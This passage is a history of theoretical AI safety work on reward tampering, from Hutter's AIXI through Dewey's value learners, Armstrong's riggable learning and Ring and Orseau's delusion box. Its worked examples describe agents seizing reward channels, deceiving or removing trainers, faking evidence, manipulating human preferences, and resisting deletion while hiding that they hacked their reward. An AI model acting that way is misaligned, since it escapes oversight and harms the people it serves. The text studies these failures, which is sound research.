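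He meant this as a point in the agent's favour, but it also supports Dai's objection, since an agent that has learned the examiner's procedure can predict the examiner's mistakes as well.

Hutter knew of the discussions on this list, since he links to those of 2002 and 2003 on the web page for a paper from 2000. The messages selected on his website, in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, deal mainly with how to define intelligence and how much computing power AIXI would require. None of them discusses control of the reward, and none is recognisably by Hutter. Dai later wrote that Hutter had not responded to his message of 2002. According to one viewer's summary of a recorded talk from 2010, Hutter said in the question session that in some cases, but not all, he could prove that AIXI would not wirehead.

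### Did Hutter concede that AIXI would kill its users?

In 2012, Yudkowsky claimed on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, that Hutter had come to agree with the critics after some discussion with Singularity Institute staff, and had realised that AIXI "would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button". When a forum member who knew Hutter slightly asked him about this, Hutter replied, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." He referred to his 2012 article *Can Intelligence Explode?* for his views.

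Yudkowsky agreed that this denial should be public. He suggested that Hutter tended to talk himself out of conclusions he had once accepted, but acknowledged that his own memory might be wrong. The forum member had also asked Carl Shulman, who had written that a related argument of Yudkowsky's had convinced the "AIXI originators". The conversation Shulman remembered overhearing at a Singularity Summit was with Schmidhuber, not Hutter. Schmidhuber had first objected and later agreed. Shulman therefore could not corroborate that Hutter had conceded, and nobody produced a written concession.

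Another participant then quoted the passage on manipulation from Hutter's book. Hutter had not claimed there that AIXI would kill anyone, and he had expected it to resist hacking its reward.

The step from seizing the reward to removing people depends on whether they could take it back. In the earlier example, suppose that after a quick seizure there is a 0.1% chance in each cycle that the trainer cuts off the reward for good. Over the remaining 950 cycles, the agent can expect a total of

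$$\sum_{t=1}^{950}0.999^t\approx 613,$$

which is less than the 700 it would earn by serving. The trainer's ability to intervene is enough to keep the agent working. But suppose the agent can first spend another 100 cycles making any intervention impossible. It then collects 850 and no longer has a reason to serve.

AIXI could make intervention impossible by killing the trainer, but locking her out or deceiving her might be easier. The action rule compares these methods only by the reward they lead to, so whether AIXI would kill its users depends on which method its surviving programs predict to be the most rewarding. Hutter reasonably called the question open, since his formula does not settle it without further assumptions about the environment, but he gave no reason to expect that people would be safe.

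Yudkowsky also recalled that Hutter had responded to the concern by proposing a version of AIXI that discounts future rewards very steeply. Such an agent would have little reason to protect itself against distant interruptions, so it would stay where it was and press its button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds. Hutter's reply to the forum member did not mention this proposal.

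A discount can also stop the agent from seizing the reward. Suppose each cycle's reward counts 1% less than the one before, and there is no other limit on the horizon. A seizure that takes 50 cycles is then worth 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%, of a full reward from the start. Serving is worth 70%, so the agent serves. If the agent finds a method that takes only 5 cycles, seizing is worth about 95%, so the agent seizes the reward. With a discount of 10% per cycle, the agent would serve if seizing took 5 cycles, but not if it took 3.

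The discount affects honest work in the same way. With a discount of 1% per cycle, an agent that could earn 0.7 per cycle by doing something easier would turn down a useful project that brought no reward for 50 cycles and the full reward afterwards.

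## Dewey's 2011 case for learning values instead of maximising reward

Daniel Dewey, who was working with the Singularity Institute, put the scattered objections of the previous decade into formulas. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), he argued that reinforcement learning can give an agent in the real world only one goal, to maximise its expected reward, and that a very capable agent with this goal would often work against people. He proposed instead building value learners, agents that are uncertain which utility function is right and treat their history as evidence about it. The LessWrong reference entry *value learning* credits Dewey with suggesting the approach, and Bostrom took it up in 2014.

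Dewey presented the paper at AGI 2011, a conference on artificial general intelligence. By his own account, most people he spoke to there understood the argument about reward, but almost nobody thought the problem was urgent.

### Agents made of hardware

Dewey began with the theory of an intelligence explosion. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good had defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Dewey inferred that whether human values were fulfilled after such a process would depend on the goals of the resulting agents. However, his argument about reward depends only on agents being very capable, and it would apply equally if they became capable slowly.

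He then distinguished an abstract agent from an agent implementation. An abstract agent is a function that turns a history into an action, and nothing in its environment can alter it. An agent implementation is a physical structure that computes this function for as long as it remains intact. Its memory, its program and the wiring that delivers its reward are physical objects that people or the agent itself can alter. Designers can arrange some parts of the world, but they cannot define all of it as they would the rules of a game.

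Dewey used AIXI as his model of an ideal reward maximiser and took its action rule literally. In his view, an agent rewarded for winning at chess still has reward as its goal, though people will naturally say its goal is to win. Winning is its current means of getting reward, and if the same reward became available without the game, the agent would have no reason to keep playing.

### Why people cannot tie reward to their own goals

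An obvious answer is to arrange the world so that the agent receives reward only when it serves human goals. Hutter's trainer is one such arrangement, and an automatic scoring device is another. Dewey replied that these links between reward and human goals are artificial, and that an ultraintelligent agent could break them. His argument has six steps:

1. The agent is so capable that its goal largely decides what happens to the people around it.
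2. It always takes the action with the highest expected total reward.
3. Reward follows human goals only because people have arranged it that way.
4. The arrangement consists of people and equipment in the agent's environment, and the agent is able to change them.
5. Some way of changing them brings more expected reward than leaving them alone, even after counting the cost and the risk.
6. The agent therefore changes them, and from then on it can collect reward without serving human goals.

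Dewey's argument depends mainly on the claims that the agent can change the arrangement and that it would gain by doing so. He inferred the ability from ultraintelligence in general and did not examine particular safeguards. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) considered one such safeguard, a black box inside the agent that issues the rewards and punishes any attempt to tamper with it. They concluded that an agent that understood its situation would still have a motive to take control of the box. The box also issues the punishments, so disabling it would end them.

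Whether the agent would gain depends on how much time it has left and how safe its methods are, as the example of serving and seizing showed. Dewey allows for this in his published abstract by claiming only that such agents will "often" work at cross-purposes to people. AIXI always maximises expected reward by definition, but the claim that a system engineers have trained with rewards does the same needs separate support.

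An April 2011 draft of the paper made a broader claim in an appendix titled "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly". Dewey argued there that reward maximisers behave in a characteristic way. Because the rewarder's decisions affect how much reward such an agent receives, the agent will predict those decisions and may manipulate the rewarder. This motive does not depend on the intended task. An agent rewarded for chess and one rewarded for translation would do different work while the trainer controlled the reward button, but both would have the same reason to take the button from the trainer.

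### The three action rules

Dewey compared three kinds of agent. In the table, $h$ is a complete history up to the horizon $m$, $h_{<k}$ is the record before cycle $k$, and $P(h\mid h_{<k}a_k)$ is the probability that the history will be $h$ if the agent now takes action $a_k$.

| Agent | Action rule | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | $a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_h (r_k+\cdots+r_m)\,P(h\mid h_{<k}a_k)$ | A source of reward in the world |
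| Observation-utility maximizer | $a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_h U(h)\,P(h\mid h_{<k}a_k)$ | A utility function $U$ |
| Value learner | $a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_h P_1(h\mid h_{<k}a_k)\sum_U U(h)\,P_2(U\mid h)$ | A pool of utility functions and a rule of evidence $P_2$ |

The reward maximiser's rule is a simplified version of Hutter's. AIXI maximises over its actions in the current cycle and every future one, whereas Dewey's rule maximises only over the current action. Later actions are part of $h$, so Dewey's agent predicts them as it predicts everything else. This suits a physical agent, which may be damaged or reprogrammed before it acts again. But Dewey did not say how to calculate $P$, whereas Hutter had defined his prior completely.

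The observation-utility maximizer scores each possible history with a utility function $U$ that its designer has built in. This moves the evaluation from the environment into the agent, as Dai had suggested in 2002. The designer can choose any goal that can be written as a function of histories, such as maximising the number of chess games won, and a reward number affects the score only if $U$ depends on it. Dewey's reference list includes *Optimal Agents* (2007) by Nick Hay, an earlier treatment of such agents.

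Being an observation-utility maximizer guarantees nothing about an agent's behaviour, as Dewey showed in the draft. For any agent, one can define a utility function $U$ that is 1 for histories in which every action is the one that agent would have taken, and 0 for all others. An observation-utility maximizer with this $U$ will behave exactly like the original agent. Its behaviour therefore depends on the choice of $U$, and nobody knows how to write down a $U$ that captures what people want, which was Hutter's reason for using rewards.

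Dewey's answer was to let the agent learn the utility function. The value learner has a pool of candidate functions. For each possible history, it calculates how probable each candidate would be given that history, and averages the candidates' scores, weighted by those probabilities. $P_1$ is the agent's prediction of what will happen, and $P_2$ is the designer's rule for inferring the right utility function from a history. A trainer's reward can be part of the evidence for that inference, an idea that Everitt and Hutter later developed as value reinforcement learning.

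AIXI's hypotheses concern which numbers will arrive on its reward channel, whether from a trainer or a faulty cable, while a value learner's hypotheses concern which histories are good. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as not knowing the true reward function and treating every computable one as a hypothesis, which may make it seem to learn values already. But AIXI tries to maximise the same rewards it learns from, whereas a value learner's evidence about which histories are good is not itself what it is trying to get.

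The value learner judges its later actions by what it will have learned by then. *Value learners & wireheading*, a close reading of Dewey's formulas, illustrates this with a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich but does not know whether the person is at home or at work. Suppose both are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out where the person is lowers the score by 0.1. A drone that guesses scores 0.5 on average, while one that finds out first scores 0.9. If the drone judged the later trip by its present even odds, it would expect to score only 0.4 by finding out first, so it would guess instead.

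The same essay points out that the inner sum in the value learner's rule is itself a fixed function of the history:

$$U^*(h)=\sum_U U(h)\,P_2(U\mid h).$$

A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximizer with a complicated utility function, $U^*$. This function stays the same even when the agent's estimate of what people want changes. The agent has no general reason to avoid learning, because $U^*$ already specifies how anything it might learn will affect the score.

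Other writers soon adopted Dewey's distinction. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites him for the risk that a reinforcement learner will hijack its reward function, and assumes that an advanced AI would instead have a utility function over states of affairs. The mathematics took longer to develop. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists several earlier proposals for giving AIXI a different utility function, but claims to be the first to rigorously define a general class of such functions and show how to define the best policy for each.

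### A worked example

Suppose a robot tends a greenhouse and can grow one box of tomatoes or one box of flowers a day. Its pool contains two utility functions, one that counts boxes of tomatoes and one that counts boxes of flowers, and it starts by giving each a probability of 1/2. The trainer watches it water a bed of mostly tomatoes and some flowers, presses the button, and leaves for ten days.

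The button press is ambiguous, since she might be pleased about either plant. Suppose the designer's rule of evidence says that she would press with a probability of 0.9 if she wanted tomatoes and 0.6 if she wanted flowers. Then

$$P_2(\text{tomatoes}\mid\text{press})=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.6}=0.6.$$

When the trainer returns, she will give a reward equal to the number of boxes of the crop she wanted. The robot can guess which crop that is, or it can phone her and ask, which takes one day. It can also spend the ten days rewiring the reward channel so that it delivers a reward of 10 whatever she does. The table compares a reward maximiser and a value learner that have the same beliefs about her.

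| Course of action | Boxes if she wants tomatoes | Boxes if she wants flowers | Reward maximiser's score | Value learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow tomatoes | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Grow flowers | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Grow five boxes of each | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Phone, then grow what she asks for | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Rewire the reward channel | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The two agents behave the same way unless they can rewire the reward channel, so a trainer with tamper-proof wiring could not tell them apart. When they can, the reward maximiser rewires it, while the value learner phones her. The value learner would also receive the 10 if it rewired the channel, but neither of its utility functions counts that reward. Even if the robot mistook the 10 for proof that she wanted tomatoes, it would score 0 because it would have grown none.

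This result depends on which utility functions are in the pool. If the designer adds a third one that counts reward received, and the robot gives it a probability of *p*, rewiring scores 10*p* while phoning still scores 9. The robot therefore rewires the channel if *p* is above 0.9, and at *p* = 1 the value learner is a reward maximiser.

The formula also adds boxes of tomatoes to boxes of flowers as if they were worth the same. If the designer had written the second function to count stems, with 20 stems to a box, growing flowers would score 0.4 × 200, or 80, and phoning first would score 77.4. The robot would plant flowers without asking, even though she is more likely to want tomatoes. Dewey's rule weights the candidate functions by their probability but includes no method for putting them on a common scale.

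### Is a value learner a reward maximiser too?

In April 2011, Tim Tyler (2011) recommended Dewey's draft in a Usenet thread also titled *Learning What to Value*. Curt Welch asked in reply how anyone could write a whole paper about reinforcement learning machines without once mentioning reinforcement learning or the work in that field. Tyler answered that AIXI is fundamentally a reinforcement learning agent. The published paper corrected the wording by naming reinforcement learning three times in its abstract, but its eight references still include no specialist work on the subject apart from Hutter's.

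Dewey might have reached the same conclusion even if he had read more widely. *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) quotes the statement in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook that the reward function "must necessarily be fixed". It concludes from this that pure reinforcement learning is unsuitable, that an agent must learn its values, and that the reward function should only start that learning.

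Welch's objection was more serious. He agreed with the appendix about reward maximisers but thought its argument also applied to Dewey's own agents. Any machine that maximises a value needs hardware to calculate that value, so one can regard it as two machines, one that calculates a number and one that picks actions to maximise it. A sufficiently intelligent agent will realise that it can tamper with the calculator, whether the designer calls the calculator part of the agent or part of the environment.

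Dewey answered that an observation-utility maximizer uses its current utility function to score possible futures, including those in which it has altered that function, rather than trying to increase its calculator's output. If the greenhouse robot could rewire its calculator to output 1,000, the machine Welch described would predict that output and do the rewiring. Dewey's agent would score the predicted history with its present utility function, which would count no tomatoes or flowers and return 0. Demski and Garrabrant draw the same distinction between telling an agent to get high output from a box and running its plans through the box. In the second design, the box evaluates any plan to hack it, and they found it striking that this removes the problem when so many other safeguards fail.

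Bill Hibbard raised a mathematical version of the objection with Dewey. He argued that if the agent receives no reward until the horizon, and then a reward equal to the utility of the whole history, the observation-utility maximizer becomes a reward maximiser. Dewey replied that rewards come from the environment, so a designer cannot simply set their values by definition. The two agents would behave alike only if some device in the world delivered exactly this reward and the agent could not interfere with it, and Dewey denied that people could ensure this.

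Dewey's reply is right about the formulas, but Welch was also right that someone has to build the machine. The formula doesn't ensure that engineers will connect the calculator as Dewey intended, and Tyler thought such systems were likely to wirehead unless their designers took special care. *Value learners & wireheading* argues that approximations raise another problem. An agent that looks only ten days ahead will care tomorrow about an eleventh day, which its present rule leaves out. Under that rule, it should alter itself to look only nine days ahead tomorrow. A practical value learner might therefore have a reason to tamper with itself that the ideal one lacks.

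### What counts as evidence

Dewey claimed that value learners can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, provided that designers tell them what counts as evidence about it. In the draft, he had concluded more cautiously that this approach is "in some ways" less demanding than others. Telling the greenhouse robot that its trainer's answer reveals which crop she wants is less work than explaining her tastes. But if the designers make a mistake in specifying what counts as evidence, the agent may have a reason to exploit it.

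Suppose flowers grow at three boxes a day and tomatoes at one, and the robot still gives tomatoes a probability of 0.6 and flowers 0.4. It could fake a phone call in which a voice says "flowers". The result depends on whether the designer's rule accepts any voice on the line or only words the trainer herself speaks.

| Course of action | Score if any voice counts | Score if only the trainer counts |
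|---|---|---|
| Grow flowers at once | 12 | 12 |
| Phone the trainer, then grow what she asks for | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Fake a call that says "flowers", then grow flowers | 27 | 10.8 |

The robot fakes the call under the careless rule, and its trainer will probably come home to 27 boxes of flowers she did not want. Under the better rule, faking the call would waste a day and provide no evidence. But that rule requires the robot to recognise the trainer, and Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone knows how to identify humans robustly enough. Object recognition that is only decent on average could lead back to wireheading, as in Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces.

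Even with perfect recognition, if the robot can spend its day talking the trainer into preferring flowers, the answer will come from her and the robot will score 27 under either rule. Demski and Garrabrant give the more extreme example of a drug that makes people care only about taking it. An agent that measures success by human preferences could be motivated to hand out the drug, since the new preferences would be easy to satisfy. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing such designs by imagining that the agent has a magic button that rewrites human brains, and asking whether pressing it would raise the agent's expected utility.

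Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, worked out what conditions a rule of evidence would have to satisfy. He imagined an agent that gives even odds to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Suppose it already expects its programmer to answer "cake" if it asks. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. It therefore prefers not to ask, because the odds then stay even and causing three deaths scores 0.5 × 3, or 1.5.

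An agent that learned ordinary facts this way would be irrational, because it should already believe whatever it knows the evidence will show. Armstrong proposed a matching condition for values, which he called "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each utility function afterwards must equal the probability it gives that function now, so an agent that expects to hear "cake" would have to value cake already.

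Armstrong found that this condition was still not enough. Suppose the agent can produce three of one thing but only one of the other, and will soon discover which is the harder to produce. If it expects to hear that the harder option is the right one, it expects a score of 1 if it asks and 1.5 if it doesn't, so it again avoids the question. Yet the condition is met, because the agent's expected odds on cake and death are even whether or not it asks. Armstrong therefore required the condition to hold given any fact the agent might learn.

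In a footnote, he also criticised Dewey's own formula for not distinguishing between worlds that look the same to the agent. In the greenhouse, a skilled impostor might answer the trainer's phone. The robot's history would be the same as if the trainer had answered, so $P_2$ would give the same probabilities in both cases. In Armstrong's version, the probability of a utility function depends on the world the agent is in, so an impostor's answer can count differently from the trainer's.

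### Agents that rig what they learn

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, developed a general theory of this problem for agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. They use "reward function" for a rule that scores complete histories, which Dewey called a utility function. They do not cite Dewey, but their formula for the value of a policy has the same form as his rule for value learners. Both take each history's average score under the reward functions that the history makes probable, multiply it by the history's probability, and sum over all histories. The paper's results therefore apply to his agents.

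The main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask, and so asks the mother. The child will do so even if asking her carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, because asking her still brings 9 and asking the father brings only 1. Yet each reward function taken separately would favour asking the father to avoid the penalty.

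They call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's behaviour can shift the reward function it expects to end up with. They proved that a process is riggable exactly when one can relabel its reward functions so that the best policy is certain to do worse than some alternative under every one of them. Paying the penalty to ask the mother is a sacrifice of this kind.

They also defined a stronger form of protection. A process is "uninfluenceable" if the right reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent merely finds out which environment it is in:

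$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Here $R$ is a reward function and $\mu$ is a possible environment. The agent's actions can affect what it learns about $\mu$, but not which $R$ belongs to each $\mu$. The same is true for the child if the parents are sure to agree, since asking either one reveals the same fact.

A process can be unriggable and still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for losing instead. The probability that it will want White to win stays at 1/2, so the process is unriggable, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the change. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, over a larger set of environments, that leads to the same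 behaviour. But the counterpart's reward functions can be strange, such as one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function, so the equivalence does not make the chess agent play as its designers intended.

They tested these ideas on a grid of twelve squares. Money, which is worth 10 to a banker, is one step north of the agent, and a stethoscope, which is worth 1 to a doctor, is one step south. The father is one step west and the mother is two steps east. Each step takes 0.1 off the agent's score. If the agent asks nobody, it treats the two careers as equally likely. They trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared it with a version that always treats the mother's answer as correct.

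| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the mother's answer | Score of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

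When the parents' answers are certain, the ordinary agent could work out what each will say, but it behaves as though only a spoken answer counts. It walks to the mother even though it can predict her answer, and it avoids both parents when it can predict that the answer will be unwelcome. The experiment shows that ordinary learning algorithms find and exploit flaws in the rule of evidence. It is tiny, and its designers wrote in the flaw themselves, so it does not show how often such flaws would occur in practice.

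Dewey had partly anticipated this, noting that an agent cannot deliberately make one utility function more probable if the probabilities over utility functions are well behaved. The later work shows that this condition is hard to meet and that his formula does not guarantee it. A value learner may well have a reason to control the trainer's answers, even though it has no reason to seize a button that its utility functions ignore.

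Armstrong and colleagues also describe a repair that works for any learning process. Suppose an agent has to maximise whatever reward function it finds in an envelope in an hour. It can write one itself and put it there. The repair is to tell the agent to maximise the function that people would have put in the envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent would then learn nothing about the right function by writing its own. The comparison agent on the grid used the same method, with a fixed default policy of walking to the mother.

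This repair requires designers to settle in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent, and Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. In the greenhouse, the robot would have to grow whatever the trainer would have asked for if it had never been switched on. Faking a call or persuading her to change her request would no longer help it. But if it found blight in the tomatoes and she sensibly switched to flowers in response, it would have to ignore that change as well.

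## Ring and Orseau's delusion box and Hibbard's answer, 2011–2012

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave a more formal treatment of wireheading at the 2011 conference where Dewey presented his paper. Ring worked at IDSIA, where Hutter had developed AIXI, and Orseau at AgroParisTech in Paris. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), they worked out what AIXI and three similar agents would do if able to rewrite their own percepts. Hutter had guessed that AIXI would resist hacking its reward because doing so was unlikely to help it survive. Under Ring and Orseau's assumptions, AIXI would hack the reward and then devote itself to surviving.

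### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, where the agent's task lies, and a delusion box, through which every percept passes on its way to the agent. The box is a function from percepts to percepts, and the agent chooses the function. Each action has two parts: a program $d_t$ for the box to run and an ordinary action for the inner environment. If the inner environment sends the percept $x^e_t$, the agent receives

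$$x_t=d_t(x^e_t).$$

At first, the box passes on every percept unchanged. Suppose the greenhouse robot's camera shows wilted plants and its reward is 0.2. The robot could program the box to change only the reward to 1, or to also replace the image with a picture of healthy plants, but the plants would stay wilted either way.

The box stands for any shortcut between the world and the agent's input, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues the reward. It is unusually convenient because the agent can run it and still act normally in the inner environment, which has no access to the box's program. A trainer could therefore see the agent's actions but not how it had altered its percepts. The agent has to discover the box for itself, and Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to assign a box whatever probability their arguments require.

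### What the four agents do with the box

All four agents follow a generalised version of AIXI's action rule. A utility function scores the history in each cycle, a horizon function sets how much that cycle counts, and the agent maximises the expected total. The agents differ only in these two functions.

| Agent | Utility in each cycle | Cycles that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward received | The next *m*, equally | Yes |
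| Goal-seeking | 1 when the percepts satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All, each half as much as the one before | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the percept correctly, otherwise 0 | The next *m*, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the total prior weight of the environments that still fit the history | Only the one *m* cycles ahead | Not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent with the universal prior is AIXI. It programs the box to deliver a constant reward of 1. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per cycle. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if honest work would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

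$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.7 per cycle, this threshold is about 77%. It is a cautious bound, because an agent could try the box for one cycle and see whether the reward changed. Suppose 1,000 cycles remain, honest work earns 0.7 in either kind of world, and a failed attempt forfeits one cycle's reward. Trying the box is then worthwhile if $P$ exceeds about 0.23%. Ring and Orseau add that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not prevent this behaviour either.

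The goal-seeking agent receives no reward. Its goal might be, for example, to see three images of ripe tomatoes in a row, which takes ten cycles if it grows the tomatoes and three if the box produces the images. Each cycle of delay halves the value of the goal, so growing the tomatoes is worth 2<sup>-10</sup> and using the box is worth 2<sup>-3</sup> times $P$. The agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds 2<sup>-7</sup>, or 1 in 128.

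This result also limits what Dewey's observation-utility maximizer can achieve. Building the utility function into the agent removes the incentive to tamper with a reward number, but a function that depends only on percepts gives the agent an incentive to tamper with those instead. Dewey's functions can also depend on the agent's actions, so a designer could give a score of 0 to every history in which the agent programs the box, but would first have to know which actions program it.

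The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its percepts easy to predict. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining weight of candidate environments, so an environment with a prior weight of 2<sup>-1000</sup> takes about 1,000 errors to learn. But all environments with a delusion box might together have a weight of 2<sup>-10</sup>, so the agent would need only about ten errors to become confident that it is in one of them. It can then make the box output only zeros, and it never has to learn which of these environments it is in.

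The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many environments as possible. If it tells the box to print ten zeros, every environment with a working box predicts ten zeros, so the agent can't rule out any of them. If it instead looks at ten pebbles, each equally likely to be black or white, the environments that remain hold only 1/1,024 of the original weight. The agent may try the box occasionally, but it has to observe the inner environment directly to learn about it.

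Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for stricter work. The inequalities for the reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents are close to proofs, if one grants that the agent considers a delusion box probable enough. The argument about the prediction-seeking agent relies on a rough count of errors. The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment, but Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly.

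Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable design for artificial general intelligence, since it alone behaves as intended. But a trainer cannot give it a task, because the agent would treat a reward as one more number to learn from. It might also study people in ways they would not like. It avoids wireheading because it never had the goal of being useful to humans, and Hutter introduced a trainer to make the agent useful.

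### Survival after the reward is hacked

So far the agents could not die, so using the box posed no risk to them. Ring and Orseau next placed the agent's code inside the inner environment, which could read and rewrite it. An external device of unlimited speed runs whatever code is stored there. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, whose utility is 1 in each cycle when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

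They then considered a simple case in which the environment can change the reward-seeking agent's code only by replacing it with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zeros. The agent still sees the true state of the inner environment, including the reward it would have received without the box. It can give itself a reward of 1 as long as its code is intact, but its reward is 0 once it becomes the simpleton. Its utility is therefore 1 in exactly the cycles in which the survival agent's is 1, so the same policy is best for both.

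This is the closest of the mortality results to a proof, but it applies to agents that already know their environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that learning agents will eventually behave the same way. They also argue that a survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. If it comes to believe that an action deletes its code for one cycle, it will never take that action again, so it will never find out whether the action has become safe.

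On this account, Hutter was right that AIXI would care about its survival, but wrong to expect this to keep it away from the reward signal. Ring and Orseau make the same comparison with drug use as Hutter, but point out that the agent, unlike the drug user, can still reason and see the world. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, says their work formalises experiments from 1954, in which rats with wires in the reward centres of their brains preferred pressing a lever to eating. Unlike the rats, an ideal reward maximiser would go on eating, just as the robot with the false battery signal would go on charging.

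Hutter's conclusion could still hold if hacking were dangerous in itself, for example if a trainer could inspect the box and deleted any agent that used it. A trainer who can watch only the agent's work has less control. Suppose 1,000 cycles remain and she deletes any agent that has been idle for 100 cycles.

| Course of action | Cycles alive | Reward per cycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 1,000 | 0.7 | 700 |
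| Use the box and stop working | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Use the box and keep working | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

After the agent hacks its reward, it no longer receives the trainer's rewards and keeps working only because she might delete it. She sees no change in its behavior. Ring and Orseau suggest that a mortal goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which to use its delusion box, and could reach one by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The reward-seeking agent could do the same.

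Survival matters to these agents only as a means to utility. In the companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) considered environments that can read the agent's code but not write to it, although the agent can modify itself. They introduced the Simpleton Gambit, an offer of very high reward to an agent that permanently limits itself to one default action. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility maximiser would accept because no other action brings as much reward. If it were mistaken about the offer, it would receive little and could no longer correct the mistake. The same reward maximiser may therefore defend its code in one environment and give it up in another.

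As in the example of serving and seizing, the agent's interest in survival depends on the reward scale. Ring and Orseau's rewards lie between 0 and 1, but on a scale from −1 to 0 an agent with a delusion box would have no reason to protect itself. A related effect occurs in AIXI itself. Some candidate programs stop printing percepts, so the probabilities that AIXI gives to its next percept can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpreted the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of its probability of dying, and proved that rescaling the rewards can radically change its behaviour.

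### Hibbard's two steps

Bill Hibbard replied to Ring, Orseau and Dewey in *Model-Based Utility Functions* (2012). Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 that machines should value expressions of human happiness, argued that agents delude themselves when their utility depends directly on what they perceive. He proposed that an agent instead infer a model of its environment from its history and calculate utility from the states of that model. This was a way to build the kind of objective Dai had asked for in 2002, one that concerns the internal state of the environment.

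In the first step, the agent looks for the program that best explains its history. Hibbard's candidates are programs with fixed memory and no unlimited loops that can draw random numbers. These programs always finish, so the search is computable, unlike AIXI's, but it would take an enormous amount of computing. The agent multiplies the probability that a program would produce the history by the weight AIXI would give a program of that length, and keeps the program with the highest result.

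Hibbard gives an example with two actions, *a* and *b*, and two observations, 0 and 1. The agent takes *a* and observes 1, takes *a* again and observes 0, then takes *b* and observes 1. One program prints 1 with a probability of 0.8 and 0 with a probability of 0.2, whatever the agent does. It would produce this history with a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin would produce it with a probability of 0.125, so if the coin program is even one bit shorter, the agent prefers it for now. If 24 of the first 30 observations are ones, the biased program is about 325 times as likely as the coin program to produce the history, and the agent adopts it unless it is at least nine bits longer than the coin program.

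In the second step, the agent asks what is happening inside the chosen program. A program that simulates a greenhouse might have one variable for the moisture of the soil, one for whether the plants are alive and one for the image that reaches the camera. The history seldom settles all of them, so the agent averages over the possibilities:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u(z).$$

Here $q$ is the chosen program, $z$ is a possible sequence of its internal states, and $u(z)$ is the score the designer gives to those states.

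Suppose the greenhouse robot has a delusion box that can show it pictures of healthy plants. If it watches the plants and waters them as needed, they survive with probability 0.9. If it waters them without seeing them, the probability falls to 0.6, and if it leaves them dry, to 0.05. The table compares a utility function that checks the image with one that checks the plants in the model.

| Plan | Score from the image | Score from the modelled plants |
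|---|---|---|
| Water the plants and leave the box alone | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Show healthy plants and water blindly | 1 | 0.6 |
| Show healthy plants and do nothing | 1 | 0.05 |

The robot that checks the image uses the box. Hibbard's robot predicts the same pretty picture but gains nothing from it, and its need to see which plants are dry gives it a reason to keep the box off. The agent scores its plans with its current utility function, as in Dewey's reply to Welch.

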